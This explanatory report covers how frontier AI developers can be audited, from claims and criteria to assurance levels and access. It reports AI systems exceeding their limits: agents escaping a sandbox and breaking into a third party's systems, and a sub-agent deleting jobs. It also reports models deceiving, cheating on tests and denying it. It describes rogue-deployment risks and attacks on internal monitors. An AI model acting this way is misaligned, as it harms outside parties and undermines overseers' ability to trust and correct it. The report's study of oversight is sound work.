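# Auditing AI systems during development and deployment: access, integrity and independence

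## What an AI audit is and why it starts before release

An AI audit is a systematic check, against stated criteria, of a company's claims about its AI systems and of how it builds and guards them. It ends in a reasoned conclusion that others can use without repeating the work. Unlike AI, finance, food and consumer goods have had such checks for decades. AI auditing is least settled for frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the most capable level. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves.

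### The parts of an audit

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that it would soon release GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without anyone guiding each step. OpenAI also stated that its safeguards brought the risk of severe harm low enough for release. An auditor could examine this second statement, which is a *claim*.

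The *criterion* is the rule the auditor checks the claim against. Here it would be OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published safety framework, which sets out the risks it measures and what it will do at each threshold. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, the policy requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. The *evidence* includes test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of prompts designed to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The *conclusion* is a judgement that the claim holds, fails or remains open, with the reasoning laid out. The people who rely on the conclusion, most of whom will never see a test log, include a bank that wants to run the model on its own code, an insurer, a regulator, and a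 hospital whose network somebody might attack with the model.

In this case OpenAI made the claim, wrote the criterion, gathered the evidence and drew the conclusion. That doesn't imply bad faith, but an auditor would ask questions that the company has little reason to ask itself, such as what counts as "sufficiently", who chose the prompts, and how well the further layers of filters handle the 8.5% that the model did not refuse.

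*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) divides the auditor's work into verifying that a company's claims are true and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards, such as laws and good industry practice. The judging matters because a company can make claims too vague to be false, such as the paper's example, "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

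Several other activities resemble an audit. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks with decoy targets nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. An auditor would want that result, and would then ask whether Astra had avoided the decoys because it recognised them. In *red-teaming*, people or programs attack a system to make it fail. A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a week without one is little evidence that it has none.

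*Certification* is a formal statement that a product meets a fixed standard, usually shown by a mark. Brundage and colleagues note that the mark of UL, a product-testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. That mark rests on decades of work on detailed standards. *Government inspection* adds the power to demand entry and punish. Policy proposals in the United States mix all of these. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, lists audits of particular uses, private bodies that certify models against specific claims, a government office that approves systems before release, and outsiders who work inside the companies. All of them count as "third-party assessment", so a buyer learns very little from the phrase alone.

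Audits also differ in who does the checking. In a *first-party* audit, the company's own staff check its work. They can see a great deal, but the company pays them. A *second-party* audit comes from someone with a stake in the result, typically a customer checking a supplier. A *third-party* auditor is neither the developer nor such a customer or partner. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), use a stricter definition. They count a contractor hired by the company as second-party and keep "third-party" for people who have no contract with it. By that standard, the firms that audit company accounts would not be third parties. In the more common usage, a paid outsider still counts as a third party, though the payment creates problems.

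### The life of a model

A model is a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer produces these weights in stages, and how much people outside the company can see varies greatly from stage to stage.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, a network with random weights learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, which takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. The model gets most of its knowledge from this stage, including knowledge nobody wanted it to have. The developer may overlook a dangerous ability, someone may have planted harmful material in the data, or the developer could leave a whole training run out of its reports. Outsiders see almost nothing of this stage. A company that rents out the chips may know how much computing power the developer used, but not necessarily what for.

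During training, the developer saves *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. Each is a working model that someone can test, run or steal. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, points out that halting a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights already exist. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists checkpoint encryption among the company's protections. Checkpoints also matter to auditors because a test result applies to the checkpoint tested, and the developer may release a different one.

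*Post-training* turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that operates a computer. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well. This can reinforce behavior the developer didn't want, because an answer that fools the grader scores as well as a correct one. An agent can also damage outside systems during training if its practice environment isn't fully isolated. Only the developer will know about the damage unless the owner of the affected system notices it.

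*Internal deployment* is the company's own use of the model, often before any public release. Staff may have it write code or run experiments. METR warns that an employee could secretly misuse a powerful model, or that an agent pursuing an unintended goal could sabotage research or copy its own weights off the company's hardware. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent these harms during internal use. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its developer intends) that can block even internal use. If the company skipped that test, an outsider would probably learn of it only from an employee, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues treat whistleblower protection as a complement to audits.

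At *release* the model becomes available to the public, so any researcher with an account can start to question it, and so can criminals. A few outsiders get access earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have found problems in unreleased models that the developers then fixed. After release, developers make *updates* to the model's weights, standing instructions, filters and tools. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the new version flattered people. Users had noticed the flattery, but they would have had more trouble noticing a slightly weaker filter on questions about pathogens.

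So the public learns most about a model after its release, when the developer has the fewest ways left to fix problems. Developers have started to organise their safeguards by stage. The headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, cover sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour at scale after release.

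### Why a model in development is harder to audit

Tests before release prevent many harms from AI, but METR argues that they are not enough, because merely possessing a powerful model, or using it in-house, can endanger people who aren't customers. For most products, checks before release are enough. METR accepts this for cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger their users.

METR's argument was mostly a forecast when it was made, but part of it came true in the summer of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox. By OpenAI's account, agents working through a hacking test called ExploitGym had compromised a third party's systems. The company calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the firm that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, held back some larger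 reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August. This is a single case, and it bears on only one of METR's concerns, since it didn't involve theft or misuse by employees. Still, the harm came from a test with no customers involved, so an audit that began at release would have been too late.

AI models are also hard to audit because they change from week to week during training, whereas a crash-tested car is the same as the one in the showroom. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, observed that the successor, GPT-6.1, already existed while people were still studying the safety documents for GPT-6, and estimated that training it took roughly a week. An auditor who needs two months for a thorough review will be describing a model the company has already replaced.

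The criteria for audits are also still changing. In late September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the work is safe enough. The company called that ideal an "aspirational north star" and said that it was still working on the framework. An auditor at the time could have checked that the documents existed, but had no written standard for judging whether they were good enough. A developer that settles its criteria while the model trains can also unintentionally choose criteria that the model happens to meet.

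The drawbacks of early audits seem like reasons to ration them and design them carefully, more than reasons to go without. Audits cost money, test results from a half-trained model may mislead, and every outsider with access is another route by which the weights could leak. METR concedes that openness sometimes reduces security. Brundage and colleagues describe how the food industry tests milk at several stages: farmers test it raw, the processing plant tests it again on arrival, and government inspectors take random samples along the supply chain. The farmer's test is useful even though the milk is not yet a finished product, and later tests can catch contamination that it misses.

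### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and the company confirmed this the same day. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The findings came from internal testing, according to the *Journal*'s report as relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

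OpenAI gave up a flagship product weeks before launch, which is how one would want a developer to behave. Its internal checks may work, but an outsider can't tell from the announcement. An outsider would need to know what the high levels of deception were compared with, whether the threshold stayed the same before and after the tests, whether GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, had met the same threshold, and whether OpenAI's engineers kept using GPT-6.1 themselves. Finding out would require the test logs, a dated record of the threshold and the records of internal use. The Preparedness Framework gives responsibility for release safeguards to three bodies, all within OpenAI. An advisory group of the company's leaders recommends safeguards, its leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of its board oversees the result.

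Being unable to check a decision to release a model is more worrying than being unable to check a decision to cancel it. If OpenAI had interpreted the same results generously and released the model, there would have been no cancellation for a newspaper to report.

### From internal audits to whole companies

Outside academics and journalists carried out most of the first audits of algorithms, testing systems already in use for bias and other harm. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues pointed out that once a system is running, it can be very hard to trace a fault to its source. They proposed an internal audit that runs alongside development, with each stage producing documents that together make up the audit report. This gave the auditor an early start and good access, but it also meant that the company assessed its own work, using criteria drawn from its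 own principles.

Two years later, Costanza-Chock and colleagues studied the people doing such audits. They catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leading figures. They found that the field had no agreed definitions or standards, and that a company's claim that its system had been audited was hard to verify. Their recommendations included mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, and a way to assess the auditors.

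Large language models then made it harder to decide what to audit, because one model can underlie thousands of products. In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Mökander, Schuett and colleagues proposed three layers: a governance audit of the company that builds the model, an audit of the model before release, and audits of the applications that other firms build on it. Each audit's findings have to inform the others, because a fault that appears in an application may have started in the model or in the company's governance.

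Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look furthest inside the company, examining internal deployment, information security and how executives make safety decisions, as well as the models. They want to avoid what they call abstraction error, which is testing one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. For example, a well-behaved model is still dangerous if it runs on a badly secured server. They also propose assurance levels to express how confident an auditor is, and acknowledge that the top two are not yet feasible. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models, so they are to some extent describing a future market for their own field. Some developers, though, are now asking for outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. Krywko reports that evaluators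 at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

An audit of that kind requires both transparency and integrity. Transparency means that the auditor can see enough to judge the claim, which for GPT-6.1 Astra would have meant seeing the logs, the threshold and the records of use. Integrity applies to both the evidence and the auditor. The logs must be complete and come from the model in question, and the auditor must be willing to publish a bad result about a company that may be paying for the audit. Meeting one requirement does not make up for failing the other, because doctored logs will lead even an auditor with full access to a wrong conclusion, and a scrupulous auditor who is shown nothing can only report that the question is still open.

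## Choosing what to audit and how much certainty to seek

Auditors first have to decide which claim to test and how sure the people relying on the answer need to be. Auditors who ask a developer for records before deciding this will probably get whatever the developer finds easiest to hand over.

### Turning a promise into a claim that can fail

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of models like GPT-6 Astra. No company could fail an audit of that promise as written, because it doesn't specify whom the safeguards have to stop, which copies of the model they cover or how much risk may remain.

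To narrow the promise, an auditor would ask who might do harm, with which copy, by what route and over what period. For Astra, the resulting *claim* might be that from September to November 2026, filters against cyber misuse ran and kept logs on every route by which anyone, inside or outside the company, could send Astra a request, except where a named manager had approved an exemption in writing. This claim covers much less than the original promise, but someone could check it.

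The *criterion* needs a number, because a filter can be running without stopping any attacks. The auditor could require the filters to stop 95% of the attacks in a set that OpenAI has never seen. The promise contains no such figure, so the auditor and OpenAI would have to agree on one before the tests. Astra refused 91.5% of the trick prompts in OpenAI's own test, and a threshold chosen after that result might well be set at 90%. Even 95% may be too low. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 14 times has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴). The criterion should therefore also limit how many attempts an account gets before OpenAI suspends it.

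For evidence, the auditor first needs an inventory of the routes to the model: the public service, staff tools, contractors' platforms and training environments. The auditor should build it from network and billing records, because a list that OpenAI writes will omit any route OpenAI has forgotten. For each route, the auditor needs the configuration history, the results of test attacks sent through it, and a random sample of real traffic to run through the filters again.

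OpenAI would fail the audit if even one route had the filters off without a written exemption, whether or not anyone had misused it, or if the score was below 95%. If OpenAI had no logs for a route, the result would be "unresolved" rather than a pass. The auditor should write down these criteria before seeing any results, because afterwards there will be a reasonable-sounding explanation for each result.

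A pass would show that the filters were on and fairly strong, but OpenAI could not honestly advertise it as proof that Astra is safe. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) see this kind of overstatement as the central problem with companies' claims, with companies testing a model on a narrow task, such as multiple-choice science questions, and claiming something much larger. A narrow question also misses harms that nobody has thought of yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) arranges assessments on a scale from "exploratory" to "specific", and an auditor would be wise to keep part of the budget for the exploratory end.

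### Model, system or company

An audit of a *model* tests what the weights can do. For example, auditors might test whether Astra, with every filter removed, can break into a well-defended network. Such tests are fairly cheap, other testers can repeat them, and they show how bad things could get if the safeguards failed.

A *system* audit covers what customers use, including everything the developer has built around the model, such as standing instructions, filters, tools, memory and monitoring. Good controls may make a model with alarming abilities safe enough, while a mediocre model may be dangerous if it can access and delete a hospital's records.

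In an audit of a whole company, the auditor also needs to find out what other systems exist. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware evidence matters because a gap in the records of chip use may conceal an unreported training run or mean that the company has lost track of its own work. Evidence about governance helps the auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence. For example, a test report needs closer scrutiny if its writers were under pressure to approve a launch.

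The choice of audit depends on the decision at stake. A bank that wants to run one model on its own code may learn most from a system audit, which takes less time and gives a clearer answer. Someone worried about stolen weights or secret internal use needs a company audit. Testing models alone is rarely enough. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* sorts AI harms by how they come about and warns that model-based approaches could neglect failures of human oversight and harms from integrating AI into its surroundings.

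### Right about the part, wrong about the company

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an accurate audit can mislead.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and assuming the findings apply to the rest. A developer runs many versions at once, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Anthropic made this mistake when it assessed itself. In May 2025 it began deploying models behind filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), those filters did not run until April 2026 on the company's human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people had access to. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the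 logging.

In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low in a published report. It later wrote that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An auditor who tested only the public product that month could have correctly concluded that the filters worked there. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 flagged ones that had not come from its own teams or from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its February rating from very low to low, and said that finding the gap made other unknown gaps more likely. A claim about *every* route, like the one drafted above for Astra, would have been false because of these platforms.

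*Configuration drift* makes a finding out of date even though the weights haven't changed. The developer may loosen a filter, connect a new tool or send some users to a different model. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on a public model during 2026. A test of those safeguards from before the change would no longer describe the current product. Configurations also differ between users on the same day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An auditor has to confirm that the tested configuration matches the live one and state which changes would invalidate the finding.

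Safe parts can also make an *unsafe combination*. A model may refuse a harmful request in one chat, yet help with it when a user splits it into innocent-looking pieces across several chats, or when an agent program links many small steps. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) recounts an incident of this kind, in which an agent started sub-agents that nobody was monitoring and one of them deleted many jobs. Checking that the company monitored the first agent would not have revealed the problem.

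Finally, a company may have *strong product security and weak protection of the weights*. The public service can have passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring while the servers that store the weights are much easier to break into. A thief who copies the weights can run them without any of the public safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier companies that have had AI research secrets stolen. Anthropic had a milder case in 2026, when a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among its most capable, which ran without the biological filters for about two weeks of that period. Nobody took weights, but the contractors bypassed the product's access controls by a route that an audit of the public service would have had no reason to examine.

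### The four assurance levels

Avoiding all four errors takes time and access, and most audits will have to accept some of these errors. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust. The table gives their description of each level. They call the cost figures loose estimates "with very high uncertainty", and the readiness dates are their expectations from January 2026. The dates for levels 3 and 4 assume that significant investment begins soon.

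| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of a model, including its reasoning text; filters on or off; some internal documents | Some model internals; samples of training logs and data; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Weights and all internals; any system, decision or relevant employee | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to facilities |
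| Methods | Auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited red-teaming; document review | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checks for deliberate underperformance; matching tested models to deployed ones | Automated monitoring of models and computing use; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Cryptographic and hardware checks; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers; attacks on the checking system itself |
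| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including relatively small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that only skilled testing draws out; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Faults outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |
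| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Expected readiness | Already feasible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The auditor's attitude changes most between levels 2 and 3. At levels 1 and 2 the auditor looks for mistakes and assumes that the company isn't lying. At level 3 the auditor starts to look for lies, and at level 4 it assumes it faces a rich and determined cheat. Level 4 audits are modeled on arms control and might, for example, verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

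They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that "most advanced" could mean companies that, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the best available. Beyond that they leave the choice open, but consider a higher level more worthwhile when a wrong conclusion would do more damage or when the company has more reason to cut corners. Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle for companies of this size. An Illinois law will require audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost the smallest of them about 0.2% of its annual revenue.

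### The comparison with financial auditing

The idea of grading assurance comes from older professions such as accounting. When accountants give *limited* assurance, they mostly ask questions and compare figures, then report that nothing they saw suggests the accounts are materially wrong. In a full audit, which gives *reasonable* assurance, they test the records and state their opinion that the accounts are fair.

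The sample conclusions in *Frontier AI Auditing* follow the same pattern. At level 1, the auditor reports that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor reports having repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure. Reasonable assurance is closer to level 3 than to level 2, because financial auditors plan their work to catch material misstatements from fraud as well as error, whereas a level 2 auditor would probably miss a sophisticated fraud.

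Even reasonable assurance provides less certainty than the public tends to think. Brundage and colleagues point to the "expectations gap" in finance, where people believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors see their job as more modest. Enron and Wirecard, for example, both committed fraud while being audited. Financial auditors also work with accounting rules that took generations to settle, so they at least know what a correct set of accounts looks like.

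### Whether any audit has reached level 2

By early December 2026, no published audit had clearly reached level 2. A company may have commissioned one privately, but outsiders couldn't rely on it without knowing about it.

The nearest candidate is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very robust against efforts to shut it down. METR's question was about companies, its access went well beyond an ordinary customer's, and the four companies had no right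 to veto the final report.

The companies could, however, leave the pilot at any point before approving the use of their information, and nobody outside would have known. They could also redact whatever they liked, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. The assessment covered four weeks. METR depended on the companies' own accounts for much of what happened inside them, whereas a level 2 auditor should rely mainly on evidence it gathers directly. METR wrote that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

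Other audits in 2026 were narrower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report, using some non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was poor evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and framing. This is a good example of why outside review is useful, but METR was reviewing an argument, much as it did in the 2025 review that Brundage and colleagues count among the first level 1 audits.

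In August, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, tested a Google model inside sealed hardware that hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest in its family, and that nobody published a safety score. The pilot tested a method of gaining access that later level 2 audits may need, and did not examine how Google manages risk.

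Anthropic could have arranged a more thorough review of its August risk report. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a section on external review of risk reports. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) observes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request such a review of the August report but did not.

### The case against assurance levels

An assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditor investigated. It doesn't indicate whether the criterion was any good, and the criteria for frontier AI are still poor. An auditor could spend three years inside OpenAI with access to everything and become very confident about whether the company had "sufficiently minimized" a risk, without anyone being able to explain what that conclusion meant. Readers who see "level 3: high assurance" will naturally take it to mean "safe, with high confidence".

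Companies can also change the criterion. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. The company rewrote it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. It now reports that its models may give such people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web. An auditor could therefore have reached opposite results about the same model, at the same assurance level, under the two versions of the policy, though Anthropic may have had sound reasons for the change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

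The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. A single level also averages over very different things, so it would not show, for example, that an auditor had excellent access to the model but almost none to the board's minutes.

An audit with a narrow scope can miss the most important questions even when the work is excellent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reconstructed the agents' message board from roughly 1,300 transcripts. The scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI's own analysis, published the same day, found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind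 the model, and said that the behaviour "was subsequently reinforced", as MINT Research recounts. No outsider checked this account of training, which was the most useful information for preventing a repeat, yet OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had undergone an independent investigation.

Brundage and colleagues concede much of this. They write that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist, and that narrow scopes let organisations meet commitments "in form but not in substance". They propose keeping the goals of auditing fixed while methods change with the technology, letting auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope when they find something, and requiring every audit report to list its exclusions with the reasons. They also want someone to measure whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Brundage is blunter in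 *The Launch of AVERI*, where he calls the paper "only a vision". He describes the first standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, as an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed gold standard to follow.

The reply is a convincing defence of stating levels, since without them a three-week test and a three-year investigation would both be called audits. It answers the problem of criteria less well, because listing an exclusion doesn't examine the excluded risk, and a promise of better standards doesn't help anyone who has to judge an audit today. Auditors don't need to wait for perfect criteria, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It graded what companies promise, so an auditor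 would still have to check what they do, but the criteria at least came from outside the companies.

### Which harms to cover

Every audit leaves out some harms, and choosing which ones is partly political. Brundage and colleagues would have audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and what they call emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm. They would leave out slower changes to society, including the loss of skills and economic upheaval, because these are hard to link to one company's action or inaction.

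They tested their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of things that have gone wrong. The list covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI and those that caused no very significant harm. The second exception weakens the test, because whoever decides which harms are significant also decides whether the list is complete. The database may also miss harms that nobody reports, such as a hiring tool turning away qualified applicants.

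The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, miss the most important ways in which risks arise, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a New York City law on hiring tools, under which audits seem to have been too narrow to change what employers did. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) go further and argue that there is no neutral list of risks to audit. In their view, people who treat risk as a technical property of models favour technical fixes and give less priority to questions of rights, accountability and remedy.

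Brundage and colleagues reasonably argue that an audit of an employer's hiring system would catch biased rejections better than an audit of the company that trained the underlying model, and they expect the two kinds to work together. But that depends on someone paying for the audit of the employer's system. Such an audit also doesn't help with harms that start with the developer, such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm. In their January 2026 comparison, company policies covered such harms only in part, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two main state laws on frontier AI, did not cover them at all. An auditor who checked only for compliance with those two laws could therefore report no problems at the chatbot's developer.

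## What the developer must open to the auditor

Once an auditor has settled on a claim to examine, the developer usually decides, at present, what evidence to hand over. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that outsiders would work inside the company with access like an employee's, and acknowledged that there are still no standards for what such evaluators should see. Without a standard, the best guide to what the developer should provide is the question the auditor wants to answer.

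### What each kind of access adds

Suppose the question is whether a company's AI agents cheat, meaning that they get a good score on a task without doing it properly.

With the *public product*, an auditor can set the agents a few hundred tasks and count how often they cheat. This measures what customers get, filters included, but it can't separate the model's behavior from the filters' effects. If an agent won't write malware, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked a model that would have complied.

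An *API without safeguards* shows the auditor what the model could do for someone who got past its filters or stole its weights. An API is the connection through which other programs send requests to a model. To provide one without safeguards, the developer can switch off the filters on the auditor's account or supply a version of the model with little safety training. Developers are lukewarm about this. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says only that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful".

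*Reasoning text* is the working that a model writes out before it answers, which developers usually hide from customers. It can reveal whether an agent that broke a rule had noticed the rule, but it is an incomplete record. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported how five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had behaved in hacking tests. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 tests, and even the model that cheated least did so in 7.8%, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). Reading the models' reasoning did not catch every case. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most of the models would not admit to cheating when asked. OpenAI likewise concluded from its own tests of GPT-6 Astra that auditors need techniques beyond examining the reasoning.

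*Token probabilities* help an auditor measure how likely rare behaviour is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, but the product shows the customer only the one it picked. If a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 requests, an auditor needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor with access to the probabilities can calculate how likely that reply is by running the model once and multiplying the probabilities of each word in the reply. The result covers only that exact wording, so the true risk will be higher once paraphrases are counted.

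*Fine-tuning* is further training on examples that the auditor chooses. It lets the auditor test whether safety training removed an ability or only taught the model not to display it. If a few hundred examples restore the ability, someone who stole the weights could restore it too. The Frontier Model Forum itself reports that adversarial testing has found that safety training is often shallow and leaves harmful abilities accessible.

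Access to the *weights and activations* lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings. Activations are the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a request. The auditor can use them to calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, whereas an outsider has to guess. The auditor can also search for internal signs that the model is treating a task as a test, and check whether it behaves worse when the auditor suppresses them. Researchers have measured how much this access helps by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them.

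The auditor also needs the *training data and logs* to explain where the cheating came from. These include the practice tasks, the programs that graded them and the scores over time. METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face did not cover these. An auditor with only the weights could establish that the model had learned to cheat, but not which grader had rewarded the cheating or whether the next model was being trained with the same grader.

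So far the auditor has also taken the company's word for which models exist, but can check it against *compute records*. A cluster of 100,000 chips running for 30 days provides 72 million chip-hours. If the training runs and services on the company's list add up to 60 million, the auditor should ask about the other 12 million. Failed jobs and idle machines may explain the difference, but there should be records of those too.

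*Incident reports* show the auditor what has already gone wrong inside the company, which tests can only suggest, but they include only what the company noticed. METR's *Updates* report that in March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and that in October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, so an empty incident file at either company would have been weak evidence that nothing had happened.

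*Decision records*, such as minutes, drafts and approvals, show who knew about a problem and what they did about it. Testing the model can't replace these records. For example, no test of GPT-6.1 Astra could show whether OpenAI had kept its threshold fixed.

*Staff interviews* give the auditor information that nobody wrote down. The Frontier Model Forum notes that documents describe how a company designed its safeguards, which may differ from how the safeguards work in practice. For example, an engineer may know that everyone switches off a certain monitor because it is slow. The auditor should choose whom to interview and see them without a manager present, because otherwise staff will mostly repeat what is in the documents.

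An auditor can have one of these kinds of access without having the others. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its models, and METR lists its evaluations of them as done without company involvement. Anyone can study the internals of those models closely and still know nothing about DeepSeek's incidents, unreleased models or decisions.

### Whether testing from outside is enough

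In 2024 Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to more than a system's inputs and outputs. There are too many possible inputs to try them all, so a tester may miss the rare ones that cause failures. A tester also can't study the parts of a system separately. Results can be misleading, because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and the usual ways of explaining a model's behaviour from outside are often unreliable. Even when a tester finds a failure, it gives few clues about how to fix it.

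"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors should have white-box access, which lets them run stronger attacks, study the model's internals and fine-tune it. It also calls for "outside-the-box" access to information such as code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results. It asks auditors to disclose what access they had so that readers can interpret the findings.

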